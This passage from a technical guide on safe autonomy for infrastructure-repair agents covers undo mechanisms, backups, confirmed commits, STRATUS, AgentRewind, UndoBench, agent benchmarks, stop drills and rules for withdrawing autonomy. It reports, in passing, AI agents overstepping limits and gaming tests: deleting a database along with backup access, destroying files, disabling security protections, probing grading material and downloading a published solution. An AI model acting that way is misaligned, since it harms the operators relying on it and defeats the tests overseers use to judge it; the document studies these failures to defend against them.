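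To replay, the system needs an operation log, which lists what users asked for. Brown and Patterson recorded each request before it reached the server, because the server might handle it wrongly. The logged requests also had to mean the same thing after the repair. An email program may ask the server to delete "message 3" in a folder, but once the filter works properly, message 3 may be a different message. To avoid this, Brown and Patterson gave each message a permanent identifier. A log of router changes has the same problem if it records "insert this rule above line 10" and the repair changes the line numbers.

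Replay can also contradict what people have already seen. The corrected filter might remove a message that someone read at 10:00. The software therefore compared what users originally saw with the results of the replay, and usually left a message explaining why something had gone missing or changed. If the repair changed an email that a user had read and then deleted, the software could cancel the deletion and let the user decide again.

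This approach suits services that accept a small, well-defined set of requests. Brown and Patterson covered the common email operations with 13 types of request, and the email-specific part took one person about two months. An agent with a raw shell can issue so many kinds of command that nobody could write replay rules for all of them, which is another reason to give it narrow tools.

### Backups the agent cannot delete

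Rewinding works only if the mistake leaves the snapshots intact. At PocketOS, one request removed both the database and the customer's access to its backups. To prevent this, a company can keep backups in a separate account that the agent has no credentials for. If the agent has to create backups, the company can give its login permission to add them but not to change or delete them. Many storage services can also block all deletions until a set date, even by an administrator.

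A live second copy of a database keeps the service running if a machine fails, but it is not a substitute for a backup because it also copies a mistaken deletion within seconds.

Backups and operation logs work best together. If a company makes a backup at 2:00 each morning and an agent deletes the database at 16:00, restoring the backup alone loses 14 hours of orders. If the company also logs every order in separate storage, the team can restore the backup and replay the log up to the moment before the deletion.

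The company also has to keep backups for longer than an error can stay hidden. If it keeps them for 30 days and an agent's faulty script has been corrupting addresses for 40 days, every backup contains corrupted addresses.

### A change that cuts the agent's own connection

A wrong route can cut off both the agent and the engineers from the router, so the router needs a way to undo the change on its own.

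NETCONF, a standard protocol for configuring network devices, has an optional feature called a confirmed commit, which applies a change provisionally. *NETCONF Protocol* (Enns, 2011), also known as RFC 6241, describes the feature. *RFC Errata* (Hansford, 2013) quotes the rule that the device must reverse the change unless a second, confirming commit arrives before a timer runs out. The default is 10 minutes. Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* gives the same default for Juniper devices and explains that the automatic rollback restores access to a device after a change has cut it off.

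In the router network, the sequence might look like this:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The agent sends the new route as a confirmed commit |
| 10:00:01 | The router applies the route, and the agent's connection fails |
| 10:00:02 | The agent tries to reconnect and can't |
| 10:10:00 | The router has received no confirmation, so it restores the old configuration |
| 10:10:05 | The agent reconnects and reads the settings to check that the old route is back |

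The router may restore the old configuration sooner. *RFC 6241 Ambiguity* (Kent, 2019) discusses a clause that requires it to do so if the session that made the change ends for any reason. However, a router can take a while to detect that a silent connection is dead.

Some correct changes are meant to break the connection, such as giving the router a new address for engineers' access. Under the clause on ended sessions, the router would reverse such a change every time. The agent can prevent that by marking the commit as persistent. Another message in *RFC 6241 Ambiguity* describes surviving this kind of disconnection as the option's main benefit. The agent then connects to the new address and confirms the change. If it can't connect, the timer still restores the old address.

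A confirmed commit undoes a change automatically if no confirmation arrives in time, so nobody has to diagnose the fault or decide to reverse the change. However, it protects only against faults that prevent the confirmation. The faulty access-list line cuts off the shop's tills but not the agent's connection, so an agent that checks only its connection would confirm the change. A script that sends the commit and its confirmation together removes almost all of this protection.

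The default timer also conflicts with the staged release. The release software waits 10 minutes after changing the last router in each group before it checks the result, and by then the first router's timer has run out. The final group of 351 routers takes 58.5 minutes to change, so its first router would need a timer of more than 68.5 minutes. With a timer that long, a router that lost its connection would stay unreachable for over an hour. It is better to use a short timer, confirm the change on each router once a new connection to it works, and keep the old configuration on file for a later rollback if another kind of fault appears.

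Even an automatic rollback can fail. The standard includes an error message for a rollback that a device didn't complete, so the agent in the example is right to read the settings afterwards.

### STRATUS and its no-regression rule

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applies automatic undo to a series of repairs. STRATUS is a group of agents that detect, diagnose and repair faults in Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines. Only its repair and undo agents can change anything.

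Its safety rule, Transactional No-Regression, treats a repair plan as a transaction, a set of commands that STRATUS either keeps as a whole or undoes as a whole. It first gives the state of the system, s, a severity score:

μ(s) = w₁ × active alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights are positive numbers, and a complete crash has infinite severity. STRATUS records the state before the repair, runs the commands and compares:

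keep the repair if the system hasn't crashed and μ(after) ≤ μ(before); otherwise undo it

STRATUS compares severity only at the start and end of a repair, which allows repairs that make things worse for a moment. In one of the paper's examples, it moves work off a machine. Severity rises from 12 to 18 during the move, then falls to 9, so STRATUS keeps the repair. In another, it installs a bad version of some software. Severity rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so STRATUS undoes everything, and severity returns to 15.

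The guarantee follows step by step. If severity is 15 when STRATUS detects the fault, a repair that it keeps leaves severity at 15 or less, and undoing a repair returns the system to where it was. The same applies to the next repair, so severity is never above 15 between repairs. This holds only under three assumptions:

| Assumption | How STRATUS tries to meet it | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
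| Only one agent changes the system at a time | A lock admits one writer | The lock doesn't bind engineers or other companies' tools |
| Undo restores the earlier state exactly | STRATUS logs its changes, reverses them from last to first, and rejects actions that have no undo | Application data and outside effects may not return, and the rules may miss a destructive command |
| Each transaction is short | It contains at most 20 commands | A single command can take a long time or do great damage |

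STRATUS turns some destructive actions into reversible ones. When the agent asks to delete a file, for example, the tool moves it to a backup volume. This protects the file as long as the agent can't also empty that volume.

The guarantee also has limits that don't depend on these assumptions. The severity score covers only what the monitoring detects. If the faulty access-list line sets off no alert, severity stays the same and STRATUS keeps the change. The guarantee doesn't cover the states in the middle of a transaction either. Chen and colleagues call those states hidden because other agents don't see them, but customers still use the system while its severity is 30.

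Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on repair problems from two benchmarks that run live but emulated cloud systems. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, it solved 9 of 13 problems in AIOpsLab, compared with 6 for the next-best agent, and 9 of 18 in ITBench. ITBench's own agent had a reported success rate of 9.2%. They also ran the AIOpsLab problems with parts of STRATUS switched off:

| Version | Problems solved, out of 13 | Average time |
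|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 | 73 seconds |
| Repeated attempts without undo | 3 | 1,222 seconds |
| Repeated attempts with undo | 9 | 812 seconds |

Retrying from the state left by the failed attempt helped the agent solve only one more problem. Restoring the original state before retrying helped it solve six more. This is convincing evidence that undoing changes first helps, but 13 problems are too few to establish how much. The agent also used GPT-4o, an old model, and a newer model that succeeds more often on the first attempt would need to undo changes less often.

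The ITBench result is weaker evidence. In eight of the benchmark's problems, STRATUS cleared the artificial fault by restarting the failing component. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may not work on a real fault such as a wrong setting or broken hardware.

STRATUS retried at least once on more than 80% of the AIOpsLab problems, and at least five times on more than 30%. A failed attempt on a benchmark only takes time, but in production, customers might be affected by five failed repairs before one worked, even if STRATUS undid each of them perfectly.

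### Returning the agent and its files to the same point

After an undo, the agent's context still contains the failed attempt, including any false conclusions behind it. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores the agent's context and files together. It saves both before each decision the model makes. If the agent judges that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier point and writes a short summary of what went wrong. The software restores that point and adds the summary to the context, so the agent can try something else knowing what went wrong.

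Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind on 82 long engineering tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Agents that could only continue from their current state completed 62.2% of the tasks, while those with AgentRewind completed 87.8%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a separate set of tasks, the completion rate rose from 78.7% to 83.1%.

The researchers also removed one part of the method at a time:

| Version | Tasks completed |
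|---|---|
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Files restored, but not the agent's context | 65.9% |
| No summary of the failed attempt | 51.2% |
| Agent's context restored, but not the files | 43.9% |
| No rewinding at all | 62.2% |

Restoring the agent's context without restoring the files did worse than never rewinding, plausibly because the agent remembered an earlier state of the files and acted on it. An operations agent could face the same problem if it restarted from saved notes while its half-finished changes remained on the routers, so it should reread the live settings before acting.

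One task shows why it matters how far back an agent goes. The agent had to repair a program library for astronomy files and then catalogue some files without altering them, including six that were deliberately damaged. Zhuang and colleagues compare runs that all used a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini. One agent repaired the library correctly but ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. It tried to recreate them, but the new ones weren't identical. Another agent started from the beginning after each failure, which restored the six files but discarded the finished repair. None of its 26 restarts met every requirement. The agent with AgentRewind also used the wrong setting, but it returned to the moment just before that mistake, kept the repair and completed the task.

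AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's workspace. It can't undo a network request, a call to another company's service or a change in a program running elsewhere, and many of an operations agent's actions are like these. The tests also told the agent which requirement it had failed, but in production nobody has a complete list of requirements to check against.

### When nobody knows whether an action worked

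Before undoing or repeating an action, an agent needs to know whether it happened. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent renewing a $1,200 subscription. The payment service receives the agent's request and charges the customer, but the network loses its reply. The agent sees only a timeout, just as it would if the request had never arrived. If it tries again, the customer pays $2,400, but if it gives up when the request really hadn't arrived, the customer doesn't get the renewal.

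An idempotency key can prevent a repeated request from charging a customer twice. The agent attaches a unique label to the request, and the service stores the label with the result. If a second request arrives with the same label, the service returns the stored result without charging the customer again. This protection depends on the service, which will charge the customer twice if it ignores the label.

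The label also has to stay the same for a retry and change for a new request. Sah and colleagues calculate it from the task and the details of the call. If an agent changed one of those details on its second attempt, it would produce a new label and a second charge. Two identical payments within one task would count as one, even if the customer wanted both.

The main study used 12 tasks on simulated business services, including payments, databases and cloud deployments. Each of the 2,880 trials paired a run without a fault with one in which the service acted but its reply was lost. Agents succeeded in 83.54% of the runs without a fault. Among the pairs in which the agent had shown it could do the task, it recovered from the lost reply 46.72% of the time. When agents simply tried again, they produced a duplicate effect in 53.33% of trials.

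The main study used only two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. Sah and colleagues then repeated it with two commercial ones:

| | Two small models | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success without a fault | 83.5% | 80.7% | 77.7% |
| Recovery with simple retries | 42.8% | 21.1% | 21.9% |
| Duplicates with simple retries | 53.3% | 65.6% | 51.3% |
| Recovery with idempotency keys | 53.5% | 33.3% | 33.1% |

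The commercial models recovered about half as often as the small ones, so using a stronger model doesn't fix this fault. A model can't tell from a timeout what happened at the other end.

Idempotency keys seem to have helped only modestly because just three of the 12 simulated services honoured them. With the small models, every capable run on those three tasks recovered without creating duplicates. Three other services prevented duplicates in other ways, such as a database that rejected repeated changes. The remaining six had no protection, and on five of them every retry produced a duplicate.

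Sah and colleagues then made all 12 services honour the keys. The commercial models' recovery rate rose from 33.2% to 97.2%, and the duplicates disappeared. Most of the remaining failures came from invalid responses before the agent had called any tool. An operator usually can't rewrite a supplier's service, but it can find out which of its tools honour keys and stop the agent from retrying the others automatically.

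For those other tools, checking the current state before a retry can help. On four tasks with the commercial models, it raised recovery after a lost reply from 43% to 75%. It helped less when the fault struck halfway through a change. In those cases, simple retries and idempotency keys never succeeded, while checking first succeeded in 26% of capable runs, with all the successes on one cloud task. On another task, an interrupted command left behind a lock file that blocked further work, and the agent would have had to remove the file as well as check the state.

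The 2,880 trials come from only 12 distinct tasks, and the services were simulations with one fault at a time, so the percentages may not hold at a real company. UndoBench also provides little evidence about undoing changes. Sah and colleagues left saved checkpoints and compensating actions out of the comparison because agents can't take a snapshot of a remote payment service and had no ready-made reverse actions. They list a fault during a compensating action, such as a refund whose reply gets lost, as a case still to test.

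### Going back or repairing forward

Many teams keep every version of a configuration, with a note of who changed it and when. This makes it easy to restore an old version, but restoring it also removes any good changes made since. Suppose the agent's access-list mistake stays hidden for an hour and a half at the first shop:

| Time | Version | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | 12 | The configuration works |
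| 10:00 | 13 | The agent adds the line that blocks the tills |
| 10:20 | 14 | An engineer adds a route to a new warehouse |
| 11:00 | 15 | A colleague removes the login of someone who has left the company |

At 11:30, restoring version 12 would reconnect the tills. It would also cut off the warehouse and give the former employee access again.

The team could instead delete only the line added in version 13. This works if no later change depends on it. But suppose another engineer had noticed at 11:10 that the old servers were now blocked, and had removed an older rule elsewhere that did the same job. Deleting the agent's line would then open the servers to traffic. Software that compares the text of the two changes wouldn't find the connection, because the changes affect different lines. Recording a reason for each change, such as "no longer needed because of version 13", would help.

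Brown and Patterson's method would restore version 12 and then replay the later changes, which here means adding the warehouse route and removing the login again. This takes longer than deleting a line, but it is useful when the agent has made so many changes that nobody can tell which ones did the damage.

A forward repair leaves the history alone and adds a new change, which here means moving the agent's line below the rule for the tills. It is usually better if the team understands the cause and the fix is small. It may also be the only safe choice, for example if the new software has converted a database into a format the old version can't read, or if the old version has a security flaw that the update fixed.

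Rolling back is usually better than repairing forward if the cause is unclear, the change is recent and the service is down. The old configuration has worked before, whereas a forward repair is new and may contain its own mistake. This risk is greater if the same agent writes the repair, because it may still be relying on the assumption that caused the fault. Zhuang and colleagues took 50 runs in which an agent had become stuck and continued each from the same point in two ways. The agent recovered in 8% of cases when it could only work forward and in 30% when it could rewind. Those were engineering tasks in a file system, but the STRATUS results point in the same direction.

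A team can also do both, by rolling back to restore service and then releasing a corrected change after the usual tests.

A rollback is a change too, and a hurried one can spread a new fault. If 49 routers have the faulty line, restoring them one at a time takes about eight minutes, and it makes sense to check the first before continuing. The software also has to undo the steps in reverse order. If the agent added a new route and then removed the old one, the software has to put the old route back before it removes the new one. Otherwise, the router would briefly have no route.

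### Actions nobody can undo

Some effects remain no matter what the team restores. Nobody can unsend the email about the "faulty link", and a customer who couldn't pay by card may have gone to another shop. In *Rewind, Repair, Replay*, Brown and Patterson found it hard to distinguish recoverable changes from unrecoverable ones.

One remedy is to delay the irreversible part. If Brown and Patterson's email server rejected a message because of a wrong setting, the sender would normally receive a final failure notice. The sender might then react, for example by phoning instead, and delivering the message later could cause confusion. Brown and Patterson therefore held back the final notice, typically for four hours, and immediately sent a provisional one that promised further attempts. An administrator who corrected the setting in that time could still have the message delivered. Railway similarly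 waits 48 hours before it erases a volume.

Another way to keep a change recoverable is to put the irreversible step last. An agent that moves a database to a new server can copy the data, switch the users over and leave the old database untouched for two weeks before anyone deletes it. The company pays for two servers during that time, but it still has the old data if the copy turns out to be incomplete.

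A company has to decide beforehand whether to allow an action that can't wait, such as paging an engineer at night or transferring money abroad. STRATUS rejects any action without an undo, including some legitimate repairs. A company can instead send those requests to a person, who should be clearly told that no undo exists.

Exposing information is especially hard to undo. If an agent's wrong rule opens an internal database to the internet for two hours, restoring the old rule closes off access but doesn't retrieve any copies strangers made. The team has to replace every password the database contained, search the logs for signs of access and tell the people affected.

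## Testing the agent and its safeguards before extending autonomy

Some of an agent's mistakes are irreversible, so a company needs evidence of how the agent and its safeguards perform before it lets the agent act without approval. For example, if a stop button takes ten minutes to work, an agent that changes six routers a minute can change 60 more after someone presses the button.

Before the agent in the router network may move a site's traffic to its spare link on its own, the company could take six steps:

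1. Replay past incidents. The team gives the agent the logs and measurements from old link failures, up to the moment of the alert, and checks which remedy it chooses.
2. Run the agent beside people. It receives live alerts and records what it would do, but its login can't change anything.
3. Repeat each task several times, because an agent that succeeds once may fail on the next run.
4. Inject faults into a test network and into the tools the agent relies on.
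5. Rehearse stopping the agent and restoring what it changed.
6. Let the agent act alone on this one class of action, at a few sites first.

Replaying a recorded incident tests the agent on a fault the company has actually had. But if the agent asks for a measurement nobody took, or chooses a different repair, the recording won't contain the result.

Running the agent alongside engineers tests it on today's systems, but doesn't show what the agent's actions would have done. The engineers shouldn't see the agent's proposal until they have chosen a remedy, or their agreement may only mean that they followed it. When an engineer and the agent disagree, someone has to work out which was right, because the engineer may have made the mistake.

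### SREGym

Researchers break a working test system and let the agent repair it, so that they can see the effects of its actions without risking production. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) provides 90 such problems on Kubernetes. Each uses an application, such as a social network or a hotel-booking site, with simulated users. The faults range from a wrong port number to a disk that returns read errors, and some are overloads that continue after their trigger has gone. The researchers can also add noise in the form of two unrelated disturbances every five minutes, each lasting two minutes.

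The agent submits a diagnosis and then repairs the system. A language model grades the diagnosis with nine yes-or-no questions, and its verdict matched a human expert's in 95 of 100 sampled cases. Other checks test whether the fault has gone and the application is healthy. Clark and colleagues ran each agent three times on every problem:

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both | Both, with noise |
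|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
| STRATUS, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 45.9% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 26.7% |

The first three columns show results without noise. Noise hurt diagnosis because the agents tended to settle on the first plausible anomaly they found. Even after a wrong diagnosis, they repaired the system in 22% to 62% of cases, sometimes by trying several remedies.

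Agents did much worse on unfamiliar faults. Without noise, STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 got both parts right in 63.7% of runs on problems from older benchmarks, but in 17.9% of runs on the 13 problems with new kinds of fault. In nine runs with a failing disk, no agent identified the disk as the cause. Claude Code scored higher on the 13 new problems with noise (48.7%) than without it (28.2%). Noise is unlikely to help, so the difference is probably due to how much results from 13 problems can vary.

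SREGym measures success, time and tokens but has no separate score for harmful side effects. In one problem, an online shop's front end lacked a setting it needed. The agent STRATUS never inspected the front end and blamed another component's low memory limit. Raising that limit would change a healthy part of the system, but the attempt would score the same as one that changed nothing.

### InfraBench

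*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines the state in which an agent leaves a system. Its 12 tasks run in containers, on virtual machines and on physical servers, and include restoring a server's power and recovering a damaged database. The agent has full administrator rights and usually 30 minutes per task. The researchers tested 18 combinations of model and agent software, giving each three attempts at every task.

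Claude Code with Fable 5 ranked first, with a perfect result in 28 of 36 attempts (77.8%). Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 ranked 16th, with 13 of 36. SREGym's figures therefore probably understate what newer models can do.

The agents were better at restoring a service than at making the repair last or cleaning up afterwards. They passed 91.5% of checks on whether the system worked, 80.9% on whether the repair would last through events such as a restart, and 38.9% on whether they had cleaned up. The cleanup figure comes from only two tasks. In one, based on a real incident at a university computing centre, agents passed 1 of 54 cleanup checks because they almost always left the incident marked as open.

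InfraBench lowers an agent's score for some side effects, such as losing existing data or making neighbouring machines unreachable. In the university task, some agents repaired the original fault but lost marks for cutting off another server.

A separate audit used a language model to look for dangerous commands in the logs, but its findings did not affect the scores. It flagged 27 of 16,511 commands. Of the flagged commands, 22 were attempts to inspect the test's own grading material, three destroyed files, and two switched off a security protection across several machines. Gao and colleagues warn that some logs are missing and the audit may not have covered every command, so these counts cannot be used to calculate a rate of harm.

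Diagnosing a damaged database can cause further data loss, because opening it can trigger a routine that discards the data needed for recovery. With 13 of the 18 combinations, the agent at least once opened a damaged database before saving the database's log of recent changes. A team that has classified "open the database" as read-only should therefore test that assumption on a copy.

One agent downloaded the published solution to a task. A company that replays its own incidents can have the same problem if the agent can search a wiki that contains the engineers' later report. The team should hide everything written after the alert from the agent.

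### Google's nightly tests

Google tests its agents every night on a changing set of its own recent incidents. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that a language model grades the investigation, while ordinary software checks the final remedy. A remedy gets credit only if it matches the recorded answer exactly, including details such as which program to roll back and to which version.

The recorded answers have three levels of quality. Software guesses the "Bronze" answers, and experts verify the "Gold" ones. "Silver" answers also come from software, but Google uses the Gold answers to estimate their reliability. To collect Gold answers, the incident software suggests what the engineer did to stop the harm, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects the suggestion.

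Errors in the recorded answers can make a good agent look worse. Suppose the agent is right in 95% of incidents and the recorded answer is right in 90%. If their errors are unrelated and they never give the same wrong answer, the agent will score 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. But if the agent and the labelling software share a misconception, the test will mark a wrong answer as correct. Having engineers check the recorded answers reduces both problems, though a tired engineer could accept an inaccurate suggestion from the software.

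Google's tests are closer to its daily work than SREGym or InfraBench, and they stay up to date. However, comparing a proposed remedy with a recorded one can't reveal side effects, because nobody carries out the proposal. The comparison may also mark down a different remedy that would have worked. Papapanagiotou and colleagues publish no success rates from these tests, so outsiders can't compare Google's agents with the others.

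### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the agent moves traffic correctly in 50 test runs out of 50. If it fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 50 test runs with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 5.8%, or one failure in 17 runs. Getting the bound below 1% takes 299 runs with no failures, or about 470 runs if one fails.

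The formula assumes that each run provides new information, but 300 repeats of one scenario provide less than 300 different scenarios would. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) asked three models to extract official hazard statements for nine chemicals, ten times per chemical. They had 267 usable results but put the effective sample size somewhere between 9 and 267. If every run had succeeded, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been 1.1% with 267 independent results, but 28% with nine.

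The smallest model's 30 failures all came from three chemicals that it got wrong on all ten attempts. After the first attempt at each chemical, the other nine added almost no information.

In the router network, 300 runs on one dead link would show how reliably the agent handles that link, but not what it does with a link that loses one packet in ten. The team could instead use 60 different incidents, run each five times, and count an incident as passed only if all five runs succeed. If all 60 pass, the upper bound is about 4.9% for the share of similar incidents in which the agent would fail at least once in five runs.

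It is hard to create test situations that differ meaningfully. Clark and colleagues count 3,623 ways to pair one of their faults with a component it could affect, and their 90 problems cover 2.5% of these. But many of the pairs put the same fault in a different component, and Gao and colleagues warn that superficial variants don't add real coverage.

The bound also depends on the mix of incidents. If 10% of a company's incidents were unfamiliar and the rest resembled the older benchmark problems, STRATUS's SREGym results would imply a success rate of about 59%. If 40% were unfamiliar, the rate would be about 45%. A company should therefore report results for each kind of incident and weight them by how often that kind occurs in its own records.

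### Severe failures behind a good average

An average success rate doesn't measure how much damage each failure does. Suppose one agent makes 1,000 changes and fails 20 times, each time taking one site offline for five minutes. Another agent also makes 1,000 changes and fails twice, but one of those failures takes all 400 sites offline for an hour. The second agent has the better success rate, 99.8% against 98%, but it causes at least 24,000 site-minutes of lost service (400 × 60), compared with 100 for the first.

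Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, estimate risk as the chance of a violation multiplied by its average severity. They note that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic, so a small test may include none of the catastrophic ones in its average. An agent that causes a disaster on average once in 1,000 runs has a 74% chance of completing 300 runs without one.

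Random testing is an inefficient way to find such failures. Pan and colleagues recommend concentrating tests on conditions that make failures more likely or more severe. For the routers, these might include a site whose spare link is already full, or two sites that share one spare link. Where even one failure would be unacceptable, limiting the agent's permissions is a better safeguard than relying on a test score.

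### When several checks miss the same error

A company might rely on three checks, such as a network verifier, a reviewing model and a person. If each misses 10% of faulty changes and their misses are independent, 0.1% of faulty changes (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) will get past all three.

Now suppose half of each check's misses are errors that all three miss, perhaps because they all rely on the same outdated list of servers. Tunctürk and colleagues use a standard method from reliability engineering that separates the shared failures from the rest:

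- The shared errors make up 5% of all faulty changes, and all three checks miss them.
- Each check also misses another 5% of all faulty changes, which is 5.3% of the remaining 95%. All three miss one of these in about 0.01% of cases.
- Together, the checks miss about 5%.

Out of 1,000 faulty changes, 50 would get through instead of one. A fourth check with the same blind spot would make almost no difference.

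Blind spots can overlap far more than this. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent passed its work to another. When both used the same fairly small model, they failed together on 90% of the tasks on which either failed. If both fail equally often, then when one fails, the other also fails about 95% of the time. Some failures may have passed from the first agent to the second along with the work.

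Giving the second agent a different model significantly reduced the overlap, but choosing that model from a different company had no significant further effect. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more wrong answers, but both results suggest that coming from different companies is weak evidence that models are independent.

A team can look for shared blind spots by planting known errors in test changes and running every check on each change, even after one check rejects it. Suppose the team plants 200 errors and each of three checks misses 20. If the misses were independent, an average of 0.2 errors would get past all three checks. If ten errors get past all three, the checks share a blind spot.

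Comparing two checks at a time helps to show where they share a weakness. If the reviewing model misses 10 of the 20 errors that the verifier missed, but only 10 of the 180 that the verifier caught, the two checks are far from independent. The team should then read the errors that both missed and look for a common cause. If all of them involve servers missing from the same list, a check based on traffic logs will help more than another reviewing model.

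The planted errors should include real ones from past incidents, because people tend to invent the kinds of error their checks already cover. 200 planted errors are also too few to show a very low miss rate. Even if none got past all three checks, the upper bound on the combined miss rate would be 1.5%. Showing a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000.

The software that combines the checks can also fail. If three independent checks together miss 0.1% of faulty changes, and this software wrongly lets through 1% of the changes it should block, the whole system misses about 1.1%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an effective gate from an advisory review, which can record a rejection without preventing the action. The team should therefore submit a faulty change and confirm that it never reaches a router, then switch one check off and confirm that the gate refuses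 the change instead of treating the missing result as approval.

### Injecting faults and timing the safeguards

The team also needs to know how the agent behaves when its tools fail. In a test network, the team can delay a log query, return router settings that are 20 minutes old, drop the reply to a successful command or switch off the monitoring. Pan and colleagues cite experiments of this kind in which reliability depended on both the model and the software around it.

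A test of the agent works better if it injects a real defect rather than just its symptom. If a testing tool repeatedly kills a program, the only lasting repair is to switch the tool off, whereas a wrong setting in the program gives the agent something to find and correct.

The team should also end the agent's process at the five awkward moments Jarmak identifies, which range from before work starts to after the agent has recorded that the work is complete. One of them is after a command has taken effect but before the agent has recorded it. The team should write down the expected result beforehand, such as "the restarted agent reads the router's settings before trying again".

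In a stop drill, the agent could change something harmless on production routers, such as a text label. An engineer who did not build the stop control then presses it without warning. The team uses the routers' own records to measure the time from the press to the agent's last change. With the two-minute stopping time assumed earlier, 42 routers were left with the fault. If stopping takes four minutes in the drill, that number rises to 54.

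A restore drill should use separate equipment so that a failed restore doesn't damage production. The team times the drill from the decision to restore until a test customer can use the service. It also compares the restored records with the originals and notes the age of the newest usable backup. A drill at PocketOS could have shown beforehand how old its newest usable backup was. Because one fast result may be luck, a company should repeat both drills and plan around the slowest result.

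### Raising and lowering autonomy

Google lets an agent act alone in a given situation only after it has matched the Gold answers at a high rate for a sustained period. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't say what rate or period Google requires.

Jarmak recommends raising authority one step at a time within each class of action, without using evidence from one class to justify more authority in another. A good record of moving traffic would therefore not justify letting the agent restart routers. Although both jobs require the agent to read logs and diagnose faults, tests of traffic moves don't cover the other risks of a restart, such as erasing evidence.

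Because engineers sometimes approve faulty proposals, the team should count what happened after each action, not how many proposals they approved.

The company should decide in advance what will take autonomy away:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The model, its instructions or its tools change | Require approval until the agent passes the affected tests again |
| The company installs a new kind of router | Require approval for those routers |
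| The agent causes one severe failure or exceeds its limits | Withdraw autonomy for that class at once and investigate |
| Three ordinary failures occur in 50 actions | Withdraw autonomy for that class |
| Monitoring, rollback or the stop control fails | Suspend autonomy until it works |

Three failures in 50 is a reasonable limit if the company accepts a failure rate of 1%. An agent with that rate would have three or more failures in only about 1.4% of sets of 50, but two or more in about 9%, so two failures may be bad luck.

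Pan and colleagues say that test results apply only to the exact configuration tested, and that any change to the model, prompt, policy or tools requires retesting the affected parts. In InfraBench, the newer Claude Opus 5 had a higher average score than Opus 4.8 but did much worse at setting up a storage system, scoring 0.47 compared with a perfect 1. Each model had only three attempts, so the difference could partly be chance, but it is a good reason to retest before trusting an upgrade. Since a provider may change a hosted model without notice, the company should also run a fixed set of tests every night.

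### An acceptance checklist

Before the agent may move traffic alone, the person responsible for the network could ask for this evidence:

| Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent can't exceed its limit | A log in which the tool rejects a request to move a second site |
| It chooses the right action | Results from at least 60 different incidents, including the exact site and link |
| It does so consistently | Five runs of each incident, with every failure listed |
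| It leaves no damage | A comparison of other sites before and after, and a list of leftover changes |
| It copes with broken tools | Results with old data, a lost reply and no monitoring |
| The checks catch different errors | The number of planted errors that each check missed, and the number that all missed |
| The gate blocks bad changes | Router records showing that a rejected change never arrived, including with one check switched off |
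| People can stop it | The slowest time from pressing stop to the last change, and the number of routers changed by then |
| People can restore service | The slowest time to a successful customer test, and the age of the restored data |
| The approval can expire | The tested versions of the model and tools, and the name of the person who can withdraw autonomy |

### The cost of waiting for proof

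While the company collects this evidence, people handle the outages, and users may wait longer for a repair. Suppose a link fails at one site 20 times a month. The agent could move the traffic in two minutes on its own, but with approval it takes 15, because an engineer has to wake up and read the request. Waiting for proof adds 13 minutes per failure, or 260 site-minutes a month.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a wrong action could do:

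| | A mistake affects one site for an extra hour | A mistake affects all 400 sites for an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved by a correct action | 13 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Service lost to a wrong action | 60 site-minutes | 24,000 site-minutes |
| Failure rate at which acting alone stops being worthwhile | about 18% | about 0.05% |
| Clean, independent runs needed to show a lower rate | 16 | about 5,500 |

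If the tool limits the agent to one site, requiring 300 clean runs would be too cautious by this measure. Collecting them from live incidents would take 15 months, while collecting 16 would take less than one month, and the extra wait would mean losing about 60 hours of service. But if a mistake could affect the whole network, 300 clean runs would be far too few, and collecting 5,500 from live incidents would take 23 years.

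The calculation counts only lost service, so it doesn't suit actions that could destroy or expose data. It also assumes that engineers always choose correctly. If they sometimes move the wrong site's traffic at three in the morning, waiting for them loses more service than the calculation shows.

Live incidents alone may never provide enough evidence. If the company changes its model every six months, each model will handle about 120 of these failures, and even a perfect record would leave an upper bound of 2.5%. Simulated incidents can add evidence, but the one-site limit helps much more by reducing how much evidence is needed. The company should therefore test that limit especially thoroughly, including with several agents making requests at once.
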